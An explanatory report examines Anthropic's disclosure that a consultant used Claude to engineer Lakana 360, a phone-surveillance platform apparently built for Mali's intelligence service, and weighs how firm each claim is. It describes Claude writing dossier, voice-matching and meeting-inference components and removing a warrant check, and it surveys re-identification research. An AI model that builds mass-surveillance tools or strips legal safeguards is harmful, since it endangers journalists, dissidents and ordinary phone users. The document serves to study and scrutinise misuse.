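# How a Commercial AI Assistant Was Used to Build a National Phone-Surveillance Platform in Mali

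## What are phone records, lawful interception and AI coding assistants?

In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that a single subscriber had used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). According to Anthropic, the platform, Lakana 360, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers (profiles that draw on several databases) on phone numbers, without requiring its users to provide a court order. Nearly everything public about the case comes from that one short report, which does not explain what a phone network records, how a state ordinarily obtains those records, or what it means for an AI to "engineer" something.

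### SIM cards and the people who use them

A SIM (subscriber identity module) is a small smart card that identifies a customer to a mobile network. According to NIST's *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics*, a 2014 handbook from the US standards agency, the handset contains the radio, while the card contains the subscriber's identity and the cryptographic keys used to prove it to the network. Moving the card to another compatible phone therefore moves the subscriber's identity to that phone.

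A mobile phone user has three numbers that are easy to confuse. The SIM card carries an IMSI (International Mobile Subscriber Identity), which the network uses internally to identify the subscription. The same subscription also has an ordinary phone number, called the MSISDN. The IMEI identifies the handset and stays the same when the user changes the SIM card.

None of these numbers identifies a person. *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026), from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, counts 8.8 billion wireless connections in the world but only 5.8 billion subscribers, or about three connections for every two people. For Mali, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives 23.2 million connections in late 2025 and a population of 25.4 million. About two in five Malians are under 13, and without them the ratio is again about three connections for every two people. A World Bank series in FRED's *Mobile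 Cellular Subscriptions in Mali* (2026) is higher, at 112 subscriptions per 100 people in 2022. Anthropic's figure of 25 million is therefore about the right size for a count of the country's SIMs, but it doesn't measure how many people the platform covers.

Several people, such as a family, may also share one phone, and people lend phones or swap SIM cards between them. NIST warns investigators that a suspect may give a phone to someone else to create a false alibi.

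### What a call detail record holds

Mobile operators need to know who called whom, and for how long, to bill customers or deduct money from prepaid balances. The switch that handles a call or text therefore creates a log entry called a call detail record. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of how researchers estimate wealth from satellite images and phone data, lists the typical contents as a time, identifiers for the two parties, the duration, and the cell towers involved.

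The record below is invented. Its fields follow the European standard for GSM networks that NIST reprints, minus the purely technical ones.

| Field | Invented entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | Outgoing voice call | The entry describes the caller's side |
| Caller's IMSI | 610 00 0000012345 | The subscription that placed the call; 610 stands for Mali |
| Caller's IMEI | 00 000000 012345 0 | The handset that held the SIM |
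| Caller's phone number | +223 00 12 34 56 | The number that other people dial |
| Number dialled | +223 00 65 43 21 | The other party |
| Time of answer | 14 March 2026, 21:07:32 | When the conversation began |
| Duration | 214 seconds | The chargeable time |
| Cell at start | Area 114, cell 20731 | The patch of ground whose antenna picked up the call |
| Change of cell | 21:09:50, cell 20734 | The network passed the call to another cell |
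| Reason for ending | Normal hang-up | How the connection closed |

The standard requires the IMSI but makes the caller's phone number optional, because the network identifies users by their subscription. Operators have considerable freedom over the rest of the record, so real records differ from company to company.

The entry contains no name. To find one, someone has to look up the IMSI or phone number in a separate database of subscriber records, which usually holds the customer's name, address and billing details. A prepaid SIM bought over the counter may have no name attached, though NIST notes that the account can still hold an email address or the number of a credit card used to buy more time.

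The location is also imprecise. A cell identifier places the phone somewhere within an antenna's range, which can extend 35 kilometres, though the area is much smaller in a dense city with small cells. The change of cell in the invented record may mean that the caller was travelling, but cell boundaries shift with terrain, season and traffic, so a single change is weak evidence of movement.

Networks log more than calls and texts. In 5G networks, according to *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), call detail records also cover data sessions and handovers between cells, and the network writes them in near real time. Networks also log signalling data, the routine traffic between a phone and the network. Even an idle phone produces it, typically reporting in again after 15 to 30 minutes of inactivity, according to *Poverty Mapping*. *Human Mobility in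 Epidemic Modeling* (2025) shows a sample entry for a routine network update that involved no call or message. The entry contains a time to the second, a user identifier, a location code and a base station code.

### Metadata and content

The invented record contains only metadata, which is data about a communication. What the two people said to each other is content. If one number sends another a text message at 21:07, the sending and receiving numbers and the time are metadata, and the words are content.

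Legal definitions also separate metadata from content. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) comments on a draft EU law that defines metadata as the data a network processes to carry a message, including its source and destination, the location of the device, and the date, time, duration and type of communication. Many legal systems make content harder to obtain than metadata. Yet the EU's highest court has called the profile that metadata allows "no less sensitive" than content, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) cites research that inferred illnesses from call metadata alone. According to Anthropic, Lakana 360 collects both metadata and content, including call records, text messages and voice calls.

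### Targeted interception and bulk collection

Lawful interception is when authorities access communications through the network under a legal order for a named target. Police first identify a suspect and obtain an order for that person's number. The mobile operator then supplies data on that number for the period the order covers.

In bulk collection, the state first gathers everyone's data, or a very large share of it, and then decides whose to look at. National call datasets can be huge. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) uses 3.1 billion call records from across Brazil, covering only outgoing calls over 30 days in 2013. People search data on this scale with software, and a search for one number may look exactly like a targeted request to the person running it.

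Some requests fall between the two. The US Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes "tower dumps", in which police ask for every phone that connected to a particular cell during a set period. Such a request is narrow in place and time, but it covers everyone who happened to be nearby. A "geofence" request does the same for an area drawn on a map. To answer one, Google had to search the location histories of all 592 million users who had turned that feature on, even if only a handful of phones matched.

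### A lawful request, step by step

Suppose police are investigating a homicide and want to know who called the victim in the week before the death. Mobile operators keep call detail records for a limited time that varies by company, so investigators first ask the operator to preserve them. Then they apply for an order, specifying the phone number, the dates and the kind of data. A judge, or another authority designated by law, decides on the application. The type of order required depends on the data police want. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, it ranges from a subpoena, a formal demand for information, to a warrant, for which police must show a court probable cause.

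The order goes to the mobile operator, whose staff check that it is valid, search for the number, and release the matching records. If these show repeated calls from an unknown phone, the police must make another request to get that phone's records. Live interception of calls works similarly, except that the operator copies the target's communications to the authorities as they happen, until the order expires.

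The final step is to record who requested the data, under which order, what the company released, and when. Later scrutiny depends on this record, because a court or regulator can compare it with the order to see whether anyone took more than the law allowed.

Google's handling of geofence warrants shows how a company can disclose data in stages. Police obtained a warrant, and Google gave them an anonymised list of the accounts in the area at the time. Police picked out the accounts that seemed relevant, and Google supplied more location points for those. The company released names and email addresses only in a third stage. Police sometimes relied on the original warrant throughout and sometimes went back to a judge before the last stage. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such data is a search under the Constitution. It did not decide whether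 the warrant in that case was adequate.

Other countries arrange these steps differently, and intelligence services often work under separate rules from the police. According to Anthropic, Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. But if a state platform already holds everyone's records, someone can search them without any company first receiving an order. Any check on those searches has to be in the platform's software or in the rules for its users.

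### What a coding assistant does

A coding assistant is a general-purpose AI model that designs, writes, tests and repairs software. The user describes in ordinary language what the program should do. The assistant proposes a plan, creates the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and changes the code until it works. In 2026 a coding session can last for hours, with the user stepping in to answer a question, correct a misunderstanding or ask for another feature. A large project takes many sessions.

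The user decides what to build, gives the assistant access to files and machines, and accepts or rejects the result. An assistant can write a program that reads call detail records, but the user has to supply the records, which come from a mobile network.

Anthropic's report contains several examples besides Mali. One Iranian unit used Claude to "build, debug, and ship" surveillance tools, including a program that matched phone numbers to identities. Another gave Claude the source code of an existing case-management system and had it build a web interface. Anthropic describes Claude as the "primary engineering workforce" of the one person building the Malian platform, probably an independent consultant in Bamako. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that all the surveillance cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the company's newer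 and stronger Fable or Mythos class.

### Building a system and running it

An AI model can help write a program, or it can run as part of the finished program. For example, a town council might want a program to sort its incoming letters. A programmer could have a coding assistant write it. The finished program may then sort letters by simple rules, with no AI in it, and the assistant's work ends when the code is done. Alternatively, the program may send every letter to an AI model for a summary. That model works every day for as long as the program is in use, and it could be a different model from the one that wrote the code, even one from another company.

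Anthropic's cases include one operation that used Claude for its daily work and another that used it to build software. In the first, a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence operation had Claude write dossiers day after day from material that its staff supplied. In the second, in Mali, Anthropic says Claude provided software design and engineering support, while the finished platform ran on other models on the customer's premises. If the provider (the company that runs a model and sells access to it) closes an account, an operation that relies on the provider's model for its daily output loses access at once, but a finished program that does not use that model keeps running. Anthropic states that its ban did not affect the deployed Malian platform.

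Anthropic's wording is not entirely consistent about what Claude did with the dossiers. Its overview says that Claude designed the underlying software and did not analyse the dossiers, but its description of the case says that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers" on any phone number. The consultant probably directed Claude to write the component that generates them, because the same passage says that the platform ran entirely on local models. Claude may also have produced some dossiers while the consultant was testing that component, since programmers routinely try out features on sample data. Anthropic does not say whether this happened or whether any such data was real.

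### Open-weight and on-premises models

Most people use an AI model over the internet, and the model itself stays on the provider's computers. An open-weight model, which the press often calls "open-source", is one whose files anyone can download, including its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An "on-premises" model runs on the customer's own machines, with no connection to the provider. Open-weight models often run on-premises, but a company can also rent one out over the internet, or license a closed model for a customer's own machines. Anthropic says that Lakana 360 runs on-premises with local models, but does not name them. They are probably open-weight, because those are the easiest to obtain, and Anthropic told Axios that it has seen other actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans hindered them.

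## What happened in Mali, and how firmly is it established?

The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report released on 10 September. It covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from phishing to weapons software. The part on Mali is about 400 words long.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says one Claude subscriber used Claude to build Lakana 360 for ANSE. It says the subscriber was "likely" an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali's capital. The company tracks the case as GTG-50027, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for a person or team it has caught misusing AI.

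The lowest layer of the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from the networks of Mali's three national mobile operators, which carry roughly 25 million SIM cards. Above it are the functions that make use of this material:

- a component in which a language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number
- voice recognition, which identifies a speaker who has changed SIM cards
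- flags on people who use encryption or a VPN (virtual private network, a service that hides a user's internet traffic from the phone network)
- inference of clandestine meetings
- "geofenced" watch lists of individuals
- matching of individuals against the national biometric civil registry and other state registries

Anthropic does not explain how these functions work. A geofenced watch list presumably alerts staff when a listed person's phone enters or leaves an area drawn on a map, and the platform presumably infers meetings from phones in the same place at the same time. The registry match can supply the name that a call detail record lacks.

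The dossier component originally required a warrant. Anthropic says the requirement was later removed, the control is now off by default, and data is kept indefinitely. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and set up detections for similar activity, but this did not affect the deployed platform, which runs on-premises with local models.

Anthropic does not say when the consultant started, how long the work took, when ANSE received the platform, or when the ban took effect. It places all its surveillance cases between January and July 2026, so the ban probably fell in those months. The consultant was probably still working on the platform at the time, because Anthropic writes that the ban "disrupted the actor's software and design activities". If so, ANSE's version may be incomplete, or the consultant may have continued with another tool.

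### Mali in 2026

The army has ruled Mali since the coups of 2020 and 2021, and Africanews' *Mali’s information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (2026) names General Assimi Goita as the junta's leader. The government is fighting JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, and its separatist allies in the FLA, according to a Radio France Internationale story in allAfrica's *Le Timbuktu Institute analyse l'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans la guerre informationnelle* (2026). The story covers a study of generative AI in the conflict by the Timbuktu Institute, a think tank in Dakar. The institute published the study on 9 September, one day before Anthropic's report, and called Mali an "open-air laboratory" for the technology's use in warfare. The study was about information warfare, not phone interception.

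In early June the authorities announced measures against the armed groups' mobility, sanctuaries and intelligence networks. Journal du Mali's *Lutte antiterroriste* (2026) called the aims ambitious and the measures' effect still unproven. Phone records are an obvious tool against such networks, so the government has a motive unrelated to its critics for wanting a platform like Lakana 360.

The same platform would work just as well against those critics. Anthropic points out that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. It cites a Human Rights Watch statement of February 2025, which called on the African Union to help end a crackdown on opposition and dissent. The statement is almost a year older than the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report, and Anthropic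 does not connect any arrest or disappearance with Lakana 360. The record of abuses is a reason to worry about what the security services might do with such a platform, but it is not evidence that they have used this one against anybody.

The state has also increased its hold on the phone industry. Burkina24's *Le Mali reprend le contrôle majoritaire de la SOTELMA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state raised its stake in SOTELMA, the country's historic telecoms company, from 49% to 56%. That ended 17 years of majority control by Maroc Telecom. A government can get records more easily from a company it controls, though it can also compel private companies to provide them. No public evidence links the purchase to Lakana 360. Anthropic does not name the three mobile operators or say whether they cooperated or knew about the platform.

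### What Anthropic could see for itself

The provider of a coding assistant can see what passes through its service, including the user's requests, any files the user shares, the code the model writes and the error messages returned when the code runs. The provider also holds account details, such as payment information and the internet addresses from which the user connected. It cannot see the customer's offices, the contract or the equipment in a phone network, except for any traces the user brings into a session.

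Anthropic does not say which of these materials it relied on for the Mali case, so the grades below are based on what a provider in its position could normally see.

| Claim | What Anthropic could see | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| One subscriber used Claude to build the platform | The account, the requests and the code | Firm, though several people can share one account |
| The platform includes the listed functions | Requests and code for each function | Firm as a design; nobody has reported how well they work |
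| The dossier component lost its warrant check | The request and the changed code | Firm |
| The subscriber is a consultant in Bamako | Account details and remarks made in sessions | Probable |
| The customer is ANSE | Names in documents and code, and the consultant's own remarks | Probable |
| The platform runs on-premises with local models | The design and settings, perhaps also output from the machines | Firm as a design, probable as a fact |
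| ANSE staff use the platform | Nothing directly, unless a session touched the live system | Uncertain |
| It covers 25 million SIMs on three networks | Figures in planning documents, perhaps counts from a database | Uncertain |

The customer's identity matters most, because without ANSE the story would be about a private programmer with a disturbing project. Anthropic is inconsistent about how certain this is. In its main sentence on the case, it applies "likely" to the whole description of the subscriber, including the work with ANSE. But the case's heading and first sentence, and the overview of the surveillance cases, state as fact that the platform was for Mali's state intelligence service.

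Anthropic gives no confidence level for its judgement about who was behind the Mali operation, although it does for other cases in the same report. It has high confidence that two Iranian units belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, medium confidence that a government contractor ran one Chinese operation, and low confidence in a similar judgement about another.

Users sometimes reveal who they work for. In one of the Chinese cases, a user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state. The consultant may have been just as open, or ANSE's name may have appeared throughout the project's files. But people also exaggerate their connections. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an AFP news story, describes Russian drone developers who claimed to have funding from government and military research programmes, but Anthropic judged them to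 be a small freelance team and not an official operation.

The design of Lakana 360 suggests that the customer was a state. Only a government could expect to connect the civil registry, other state registries and all three mobile networks. Removing the warrant check is also the kind of change a customer asks for after seeing a first version. But a consultant hoping to win a contract could have written the same specification and guessed that an intelligence service would not want the check. ANSE is the most likely customer, though the public evidence doesn't establish this.

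The claim that a single person did the work calls for similar caution, because Anthropic can't tell from the number of accounts how many people were involved. It also can't see code written without Claude, so its description of Claude as the "primary" engineering workforce is partly an estimate.

### Is the platform running, and on how many phones?

Anthropic describes Lakana 360 in three different ways. In the overview, the platform is "capable of surveilling" communications on all the country's mobile operators. In the description of the case, it "monitors" roughly 25 million SIM cards. In the list of findings, it "targeted" all three mobile operators. Only "monitors" means the platform is collecting data from the whole country now. The other two descriptions would also fit a system that ANSE had connected to only one network, or had not yet connected to any.

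The figure of roughly 25 million doesn't show whether Anthropic found it in a planning document or in a count of live records. It is close to the total number of SIMs in Mali, and an engineer planning a national database would start from that total.

There is better evidence that ANSE has the platform in some form. Anthropic states without qualification that the end user deployed it locally. Axios, which interviewed Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, also reported that the government had deployed it. If the consultant used Claude to repair faults on the installed system, error messages and logs from that system would have passed through Anthropic's service, giving the company good grounds for its statement. But Anthropic could also have relied on the consultant's word.

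In another case in the report, Anthropic banned an account in June 2026 that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. Anthropic wrote that it had caught the vendor's platform at the pilot stage and had found no evidence that the later stages of its surveillance chain had been used against real targets. It added no such caveat for Mali, which suggests that it had seen signs of real use there.

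Even so, Anthropic publishes no count of the dossiers, searches, ANSE users or people on watch lists in Mali that would measure that use. For one of the Iranian units, it cites the unit's own claim to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in a year. The most reasonable reading is that ANSE has a working installation of some kind, but it is unknown whether that installation covers every SIM in the country.

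It is also unclear where the intercepted calls come from. Anthropic says that the platform has a data-collection layer, but not that Claude wrote it. Capturing voice calls on three networks requires access to the networks' own equipment, which writing software can't provide by itself. Anthropic's account fits two possibilities. ANSE may already have had interception equipment, in which case the consultant's software would have made an existing stream of data searchable and added the profiles, voice matching and alerts. Or the connection to the networks may have been part of the same project, in which case the consultant would have made much more new surveillance possible.

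### Who wrote the dossiers, and who asked to remove the warrant check?

Anthropic's inconsistent statements about the dossiers most likely mean that the consultant had Claude build the component that produces them. Anthropic's list of findings supports this reading. It describes a component that writes "an LLM-generated intelligence dossier" (LLM stands for large language model) and gives Claude's role as software design and engineering support.

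Anthropic also writes in the case description that the platform generates dossiers "without prompting ANSE users for valid legal process". This describes what appears on the screen, and an officer could still obtain a court order on paper before typing in a number. The missing prompt means officers can order a dossier without involving a court, but it doesn't show how often they do.

The sentence on the warrant check has caused the most confusion. Anthropic says the requirement was removed "at the operator's request", but "operator" could mean the consultant, who was operating Claude; ANSE, which operates the platform; or one of the mobile operators, which Anthropic mentions in the same list of findings.

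AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) translates the phrase as a request from "l'opérateur", a few lines after mentioning the three "opérateurs mobiles". French readers will naturally take this to mean that a phone company asked for the check to be removed. That would be a serious accusation, because if it were true, a mobile operator would have helped the intelligence service avoid the courts.

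The "operator" who asked Claude to remove the check was probably the consultant, not a phone company. Throughout the report, Anthropic uses "operator" for the people behind the misuse it describes, such as a "French-speaking operator" who stole passwords and one "operator" who ran a Chinese intelligence desk. It calls the phone companies in the Mali case "mobile operators". A phone company would also have no obvious say over the inner workings of an ANSE dossier tool. If so, Anthropic saw the consultant's request, but it doesn't say whether ANSE had told the consultant to make it. That leaves open who decided that the platform should work without a warrant.

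Anthropic writes that Malian law requires a court order "for the disclosure of certain surveillance records", but does not name the law, the records or the party that discloses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes this as a court order required before "an operator" can disclose records. That reading is plausible, since a mobile operator normally holds the records, but the wording is The Next Web's.

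### Gaps in the account of Claude's role

In its written description of the case, Anthropic does not say which Claude product the consultant used. According to the AFP story in Al-Monitor, it was Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. This is plausible for a large software project, and Anthropic names Claude Code in several other cases. Anthropic breaks down Claude's contribution by function only in a figure, which covers four of the platform's features.

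Anthropic's account of the Mali case also mentions no refusals, though its accounts of two Iranian cases do. It reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer. It also reports that Claude refused explicit profiling requests from the Iranian units that built surveillance tools, but that its safeguards let many of their software requests through. In the Mali case, Claude may have helped every time, or Anthropic may have left the refusals out of a short summary.

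Anthropic introduces the surveillance cases by saying that the actors in every one of them tried to get around the controls that detect misuse, but it gives no example from Mali. Without one, readers cannot judge how hard this case was to detect, because a consultant who disguised the project's purpose would have been harder to catch than one who named ANSE and openly asked for the removal of a warrant check.

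### How the press reported it, and who has confirmed it

Axios published its interview on the day of the report, AFP followed on 11 September, and African outlets covered the case over the following days. *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, from the French radio station RFI, singles out Mali and four other African countries, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic, Kenya and Sudan.

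As the story spread, some outlets reported the platform's capabilities as things it had actually done. AFP described a system "capable of monitoring" roughly 25 million SIM cards, while The Next Web wrote that the system "monitored" them. A month after the report, AfriqueITNews wrote that it was watching all 25 million "en permanence" (constantly), which goes beyond anything Anthropic claims.

AfriqueITNews also made two smaller changes. Its editorial describes the platform as inferring secret meetings from its flags on VPNs and encrypted messaging, whereas Anthropic lists the flagging and the inference as separate functions. The editorial also calls the consultant a Malian developer, but Anthropic gives no nationality and says only that the consultant was probably based in Bamako.

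Some coverage also changed the account of who used Claude. Traoré (2026), in *Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement malien*, opens with the claim that the intelligence service itself used Claude to monitor the SIM cards, though in the French conditional, which marks the claim as unconfirmed. The article then correctly explains that a consultant had used Claude to design the platform. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that Claude was listening to Malian phones. AFP's heading, "Spyware in Mali", is also misleading, because spyware usually means a program hidden on the target's own phone, while Anthropic describes collection from the phone networks.

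All these articles depend on Anthropic. Axios added an interview, but it was with an Anthropic employee. No outside researcher, journalist or former official appears to have published independent evidence of Lakana 360, such as a contract, a screenshot or testimony from someone who has used it. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The complaint is largely fair for the Mali case. Anthropic gives no indicators for it that an outsider could look for, such as the account names or template wording included in several of its other surveillance cases.

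The account may still be true. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story in which its product was used to build a surveillance system, its safeguards are not reported to have blocked anything, and its ban came too late to stop the platform. But Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, and discovering a national platform is more impressive than discovering a prototype. The central claim, that someone used Claude to build this software, therefore deserves more trust than the claims about its scale.

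Mali's government, ANSE and the three mobile operators do not appear to have replied publicly, at least in French- and English-language coverage. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since intelligence services seldom discuss their tools and a denial would be hard to check. Malian journalists are best placed to investigate, but the security services have detained some of them.

A leaked document from Bamako, or an account from an engineer at one of the mobile operators, could still show whether ANSE connected Lakana 360 to all three networks. Such a document exists in the case of S2T, where Anthropic's findings matched a brochure for one of the vendor's surveillance products. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had found the brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military and described it in 2023.

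## What can a state learn from the phone records of a whole country?

Anthropic lists what Lakana 360 can supposedly reveal about people, but gives no figures for how often the results are correct. Researchers have tested several of the same inferences on real phone data, mostly outside Africa. Their results suggest that a country's phone records are very useful for learning about a person the state has already identified, but much less useful for finding the right person among millions.

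### Contact networks

A contact network is a map of who calls whom. An analyst can build one from just the two phone numbers, the time and the duration in each call detail record. The analyst starts from one number, finds everyone in contact with it (the first "hop"), and then finds everyone in contact with those people (the second). If a suspect often calls two people, the second hop might show that those two call each other whenever one of them has spoken to the suspect, which suggests that all three are working together.

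Contacts also reveal a good deal about private life, because many numbers belong to organisations with a single purpose. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) describes an early test at Stanford University, in which an Android app copied the phone logs of 546 volunteers. The researchers looked up all 33,688 numbers in public business directories. They identified only 18% of them, but still found that 57% of the volunteers had been in contact with a health service, 8% with a religious organisation and 4% with a politician's office or campaign. They also guessed volunteers' religion from the congregation each person called most. The guess matched the person's Facebook profile for 11 of the 15 volunteers they could check.

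Patterns of calls revealed more than single calls. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, rang a family-planning clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following month. Another volunteer spoke to cardiologists and rang a hotline for a heart monitor, and a third made repeated calls to a shop specialising in semi-automatic rifles. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources. They did not check the woman's case or two others because the matters were too sensitive to ask about. An analyst can guess at private matters from call patterns like these, but five cases are too few to show how often such guesses are right.

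The finished study, by Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, covered more than 800 volunteers, 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The researchers estimated that about 25,000 people lie within two hops of a single phone number. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), they call their data "small and unrepresentative" and suggest that later work add subscriber records and cell locations. ANSE would have both if Lakana 360 works as Anthropic describes. Commenting on the study in Stanford CIS's *Your call and text records are far more revealing than you think*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expected millions of records and machine learning to give a far more complete picture of people's lives.

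Real networks can spread much further than 25,000 people. In 2018 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected 434 million call records by targeting 11 people, according to the trade publication FCW. Those records involved more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a 2020 report by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The total includes duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. The main weakness of contact networks is that numbers such as a bank's helpline or a popular taxi firm's link thousands of people who have no other connection. An analyst who treats every link as a sign of association will include many strangers.

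### Places and meetings

The geofenced watch lists and the inference of clandestine meetings both depend on location, which comes from the cell a phone is using. A cell gives only a rough location, but in a 2013 study of the records of 1.5 million mobile phone users, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points were enough to single out 95% of them. A point is a place and a time, such as the area around one antenna between five and six on a Tuesday afternoon. Somebody who knows four such facts about a person can usually find that person's records in a dataset with no names in it.

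Critics replied that people stand out only because the datasets are small. One of them, El Emam, estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out only 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of call detail records from a million people. They measured how the share of unique trails changed with the size of the sample. The share fell as the sample grew, but four points still singled out 98% of people in a sample of a million.

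For larger populations, the researchers had to use a model, which estimated that about 99% of people could be singled out in a population of 20 million and 93% in one of 60 million. They also proved a lower bound that relies on fewer assumptions, of 73% at 20 million but only 22% at 60 million. When they varied the model's inputs widely to allow for countries with different habits, the lowest result at 20 million was 43%. El Emam's method assumes that anyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person. On the researchers' own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Mali has roughly 25 million SIMs, close to the 20 million case, so the size of the dataset would probably protect few regular phone users.

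People who seldom use their phones leave fewer points. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of the population studied in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. That result covers only frequent callers, who made up 37% of the city's mobile users, compared with 80% in the United States. The study suggests that Shenzhen's users may make fewer calls or spread them over several numbers, and both could apply in Mali. But signalling data, which even an idle phone produces, would fill many of the gaps if the platform collects it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

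Location trails also reveal much more than a person's identity. Farzanehfar and colleagues list earlier studies that used them to predict people's homes, workplaces, sleeping hours, income and friends. *Expanding the attack surface* took 24 weeks of call records from half a million people and used the places and hours in some weeks to recognise the same people in others. Because such habits persist, a person who buys a new SIM but keeps the same home, job and routine may be recognisable from location alone.

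Location alerts are useful for large areas. They can show, for example, that a known phone has left Bamako for another region. They are much less useful for a single building, because one cell may cover a mosque, a bus station and the offices of a political party. If a journalist's phone appears in that cell, the alert doesn't show whether she met an opposition leader or changed buses.

Inferring that two people met is harder, because it relies on two imprecise locations instead of one. *Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions* did this with a year of billing records from more than a million people in Portugal, which listed the cell of both parties on every call. But many people share a cell without meeting. If 2,000 phones use one city cell in the same hour, they form almost two million possible pairs. Software can narrow these down by looking for pairs that coincide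 repeatedly or in unusual places, but colleagues, neighbours and passengers on the same bus do that too.

Calling a meeting "clandestine" requires a further guess. One plausible sign is that two people are often in the same place but never phone each other. That pattern fits a journalist and a careful source, but also two strangers who work on the same street. The records can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to find out by other means.

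### Recognising a voice across SIM cards

Voice recognition needs the content of calls. The software reduces each recording to a set of numbers that describe the speaker's voice, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. This appeals to intelligence services because a suspect who changes SIM cards will still sound much the same.

Researchers often summarise accuracy as an "equal error rate", the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate. Between 2016 and 2019, NIST tested systems on telephone calls in Cantonese, Tagalog and Tunisian Arabic, languages for which developers had relatively little training data. Good systems had equal error rates from a few per cent to more than ten per cent, and did markedly worse on Tagalog than on Cantonese. Newer systems are probably better, but the tests did not include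 Bambara, Mali's most widely spoken language.

Mali is a difficult setting for this technology. Many people switch between languages during a call, lines can be noisy, and relatives who share a phone may sound alike. Engineers can adapt a system with local recordings. A service that intercepts calls would have plenty of those, but someone would first have to identify the speakers in many of them.

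How ANSE uses the feature matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose, as an illustration, that the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different speakers. If ANSE compares a suspect's voice with the voices on 25 million SIMs, it will get about 25,000 false matches. If it compares the same voice with those on 50 new numbers that have called the suspect's brother, it will probably get none. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches in the national search, but the software would miss the suspect more often.

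### Flags on encryption and VPNs

A network operator can usually tell that a phone is using a VPN from the address it connects to and the pattern of its traffic, but can't read what is sent through the VPN. Flagging a phone for VPN use therefore doesn't show why its owner uses one. Banks and aid organisations use VPNs to protect their business, and other people use them to reach blocked websites. Journalists, opposition activists and members of armed groups also have good reasons to use them.

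Encryption is an even weaker sign. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, a study of British surveillance powers, wrote that about half of internet traffic and all email from the major providers was encrypted. Encryption has spread since then, and WhatsApp encrypts every message by default. Flagging everyone who uses encryption would therefore flag nearly everyone with a smartphone. Lakana 360 presumably flags a narrower group, such as users of particular apps, but Anthropic doesn't explain the criteria.

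The VPN flag is more worrying when combined with other features. Using a VPN is a poor reason on its own to suspect anyone. But when a person's profile also shows calls to an opposition party and an evening near its offices, the flag can seem to confirm a suspicion, even though a party worker worried about surveillance would produce the same pattern.

### Matching phones to the civil registry

The registry match links a phone number to a named person. Anthropic calls the registry biometric, which normally means it holds fingerprints or photographs along with names and dates of birth. Call records contain no fingerprints or photographs, so the platform probably makes the link through the name or identity number that the customer gave when registering the SIM. It can then connect the phone to whatever else the state holds about that person.

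Such a match depends on accurate SIM registration. A man may buy a SIM for his mother in his own name, or a shopkeeper may register a batch of cards to speed up sales. Names are a poor substitute for an identity number, because surnames such as Traoré, Coulibaly and Diarra are very common in Mali and clerks may spell the same name differently. People missing from the registry will either have no match or be matched to someone else's record.

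Shared phones cause a different kind of error, because a SIM can be linked to the right name and the conclusion can still be wrong. If a father uses the family phone to call a party organiser and his daughter uses it to call a clinic, the records seem to show one person making both calls, and the registry gives the father's name. When someone uses several SIMs, each card's records show only part of their life. Mali has about as many SIMs as people, and many Malians are young children, so many adults probably have more than one. Voice matching and location habits can help identify who was using which card, but they add their own errors.

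These errors are difficult for analysts to notice. An analyst looking at a name, a photograph and a list of calls has no reason to suspect that they belong to two different people. The person concerned could point out the mistake but usually does not know that the record exists.

### Looking for 1,000 people among 25 million

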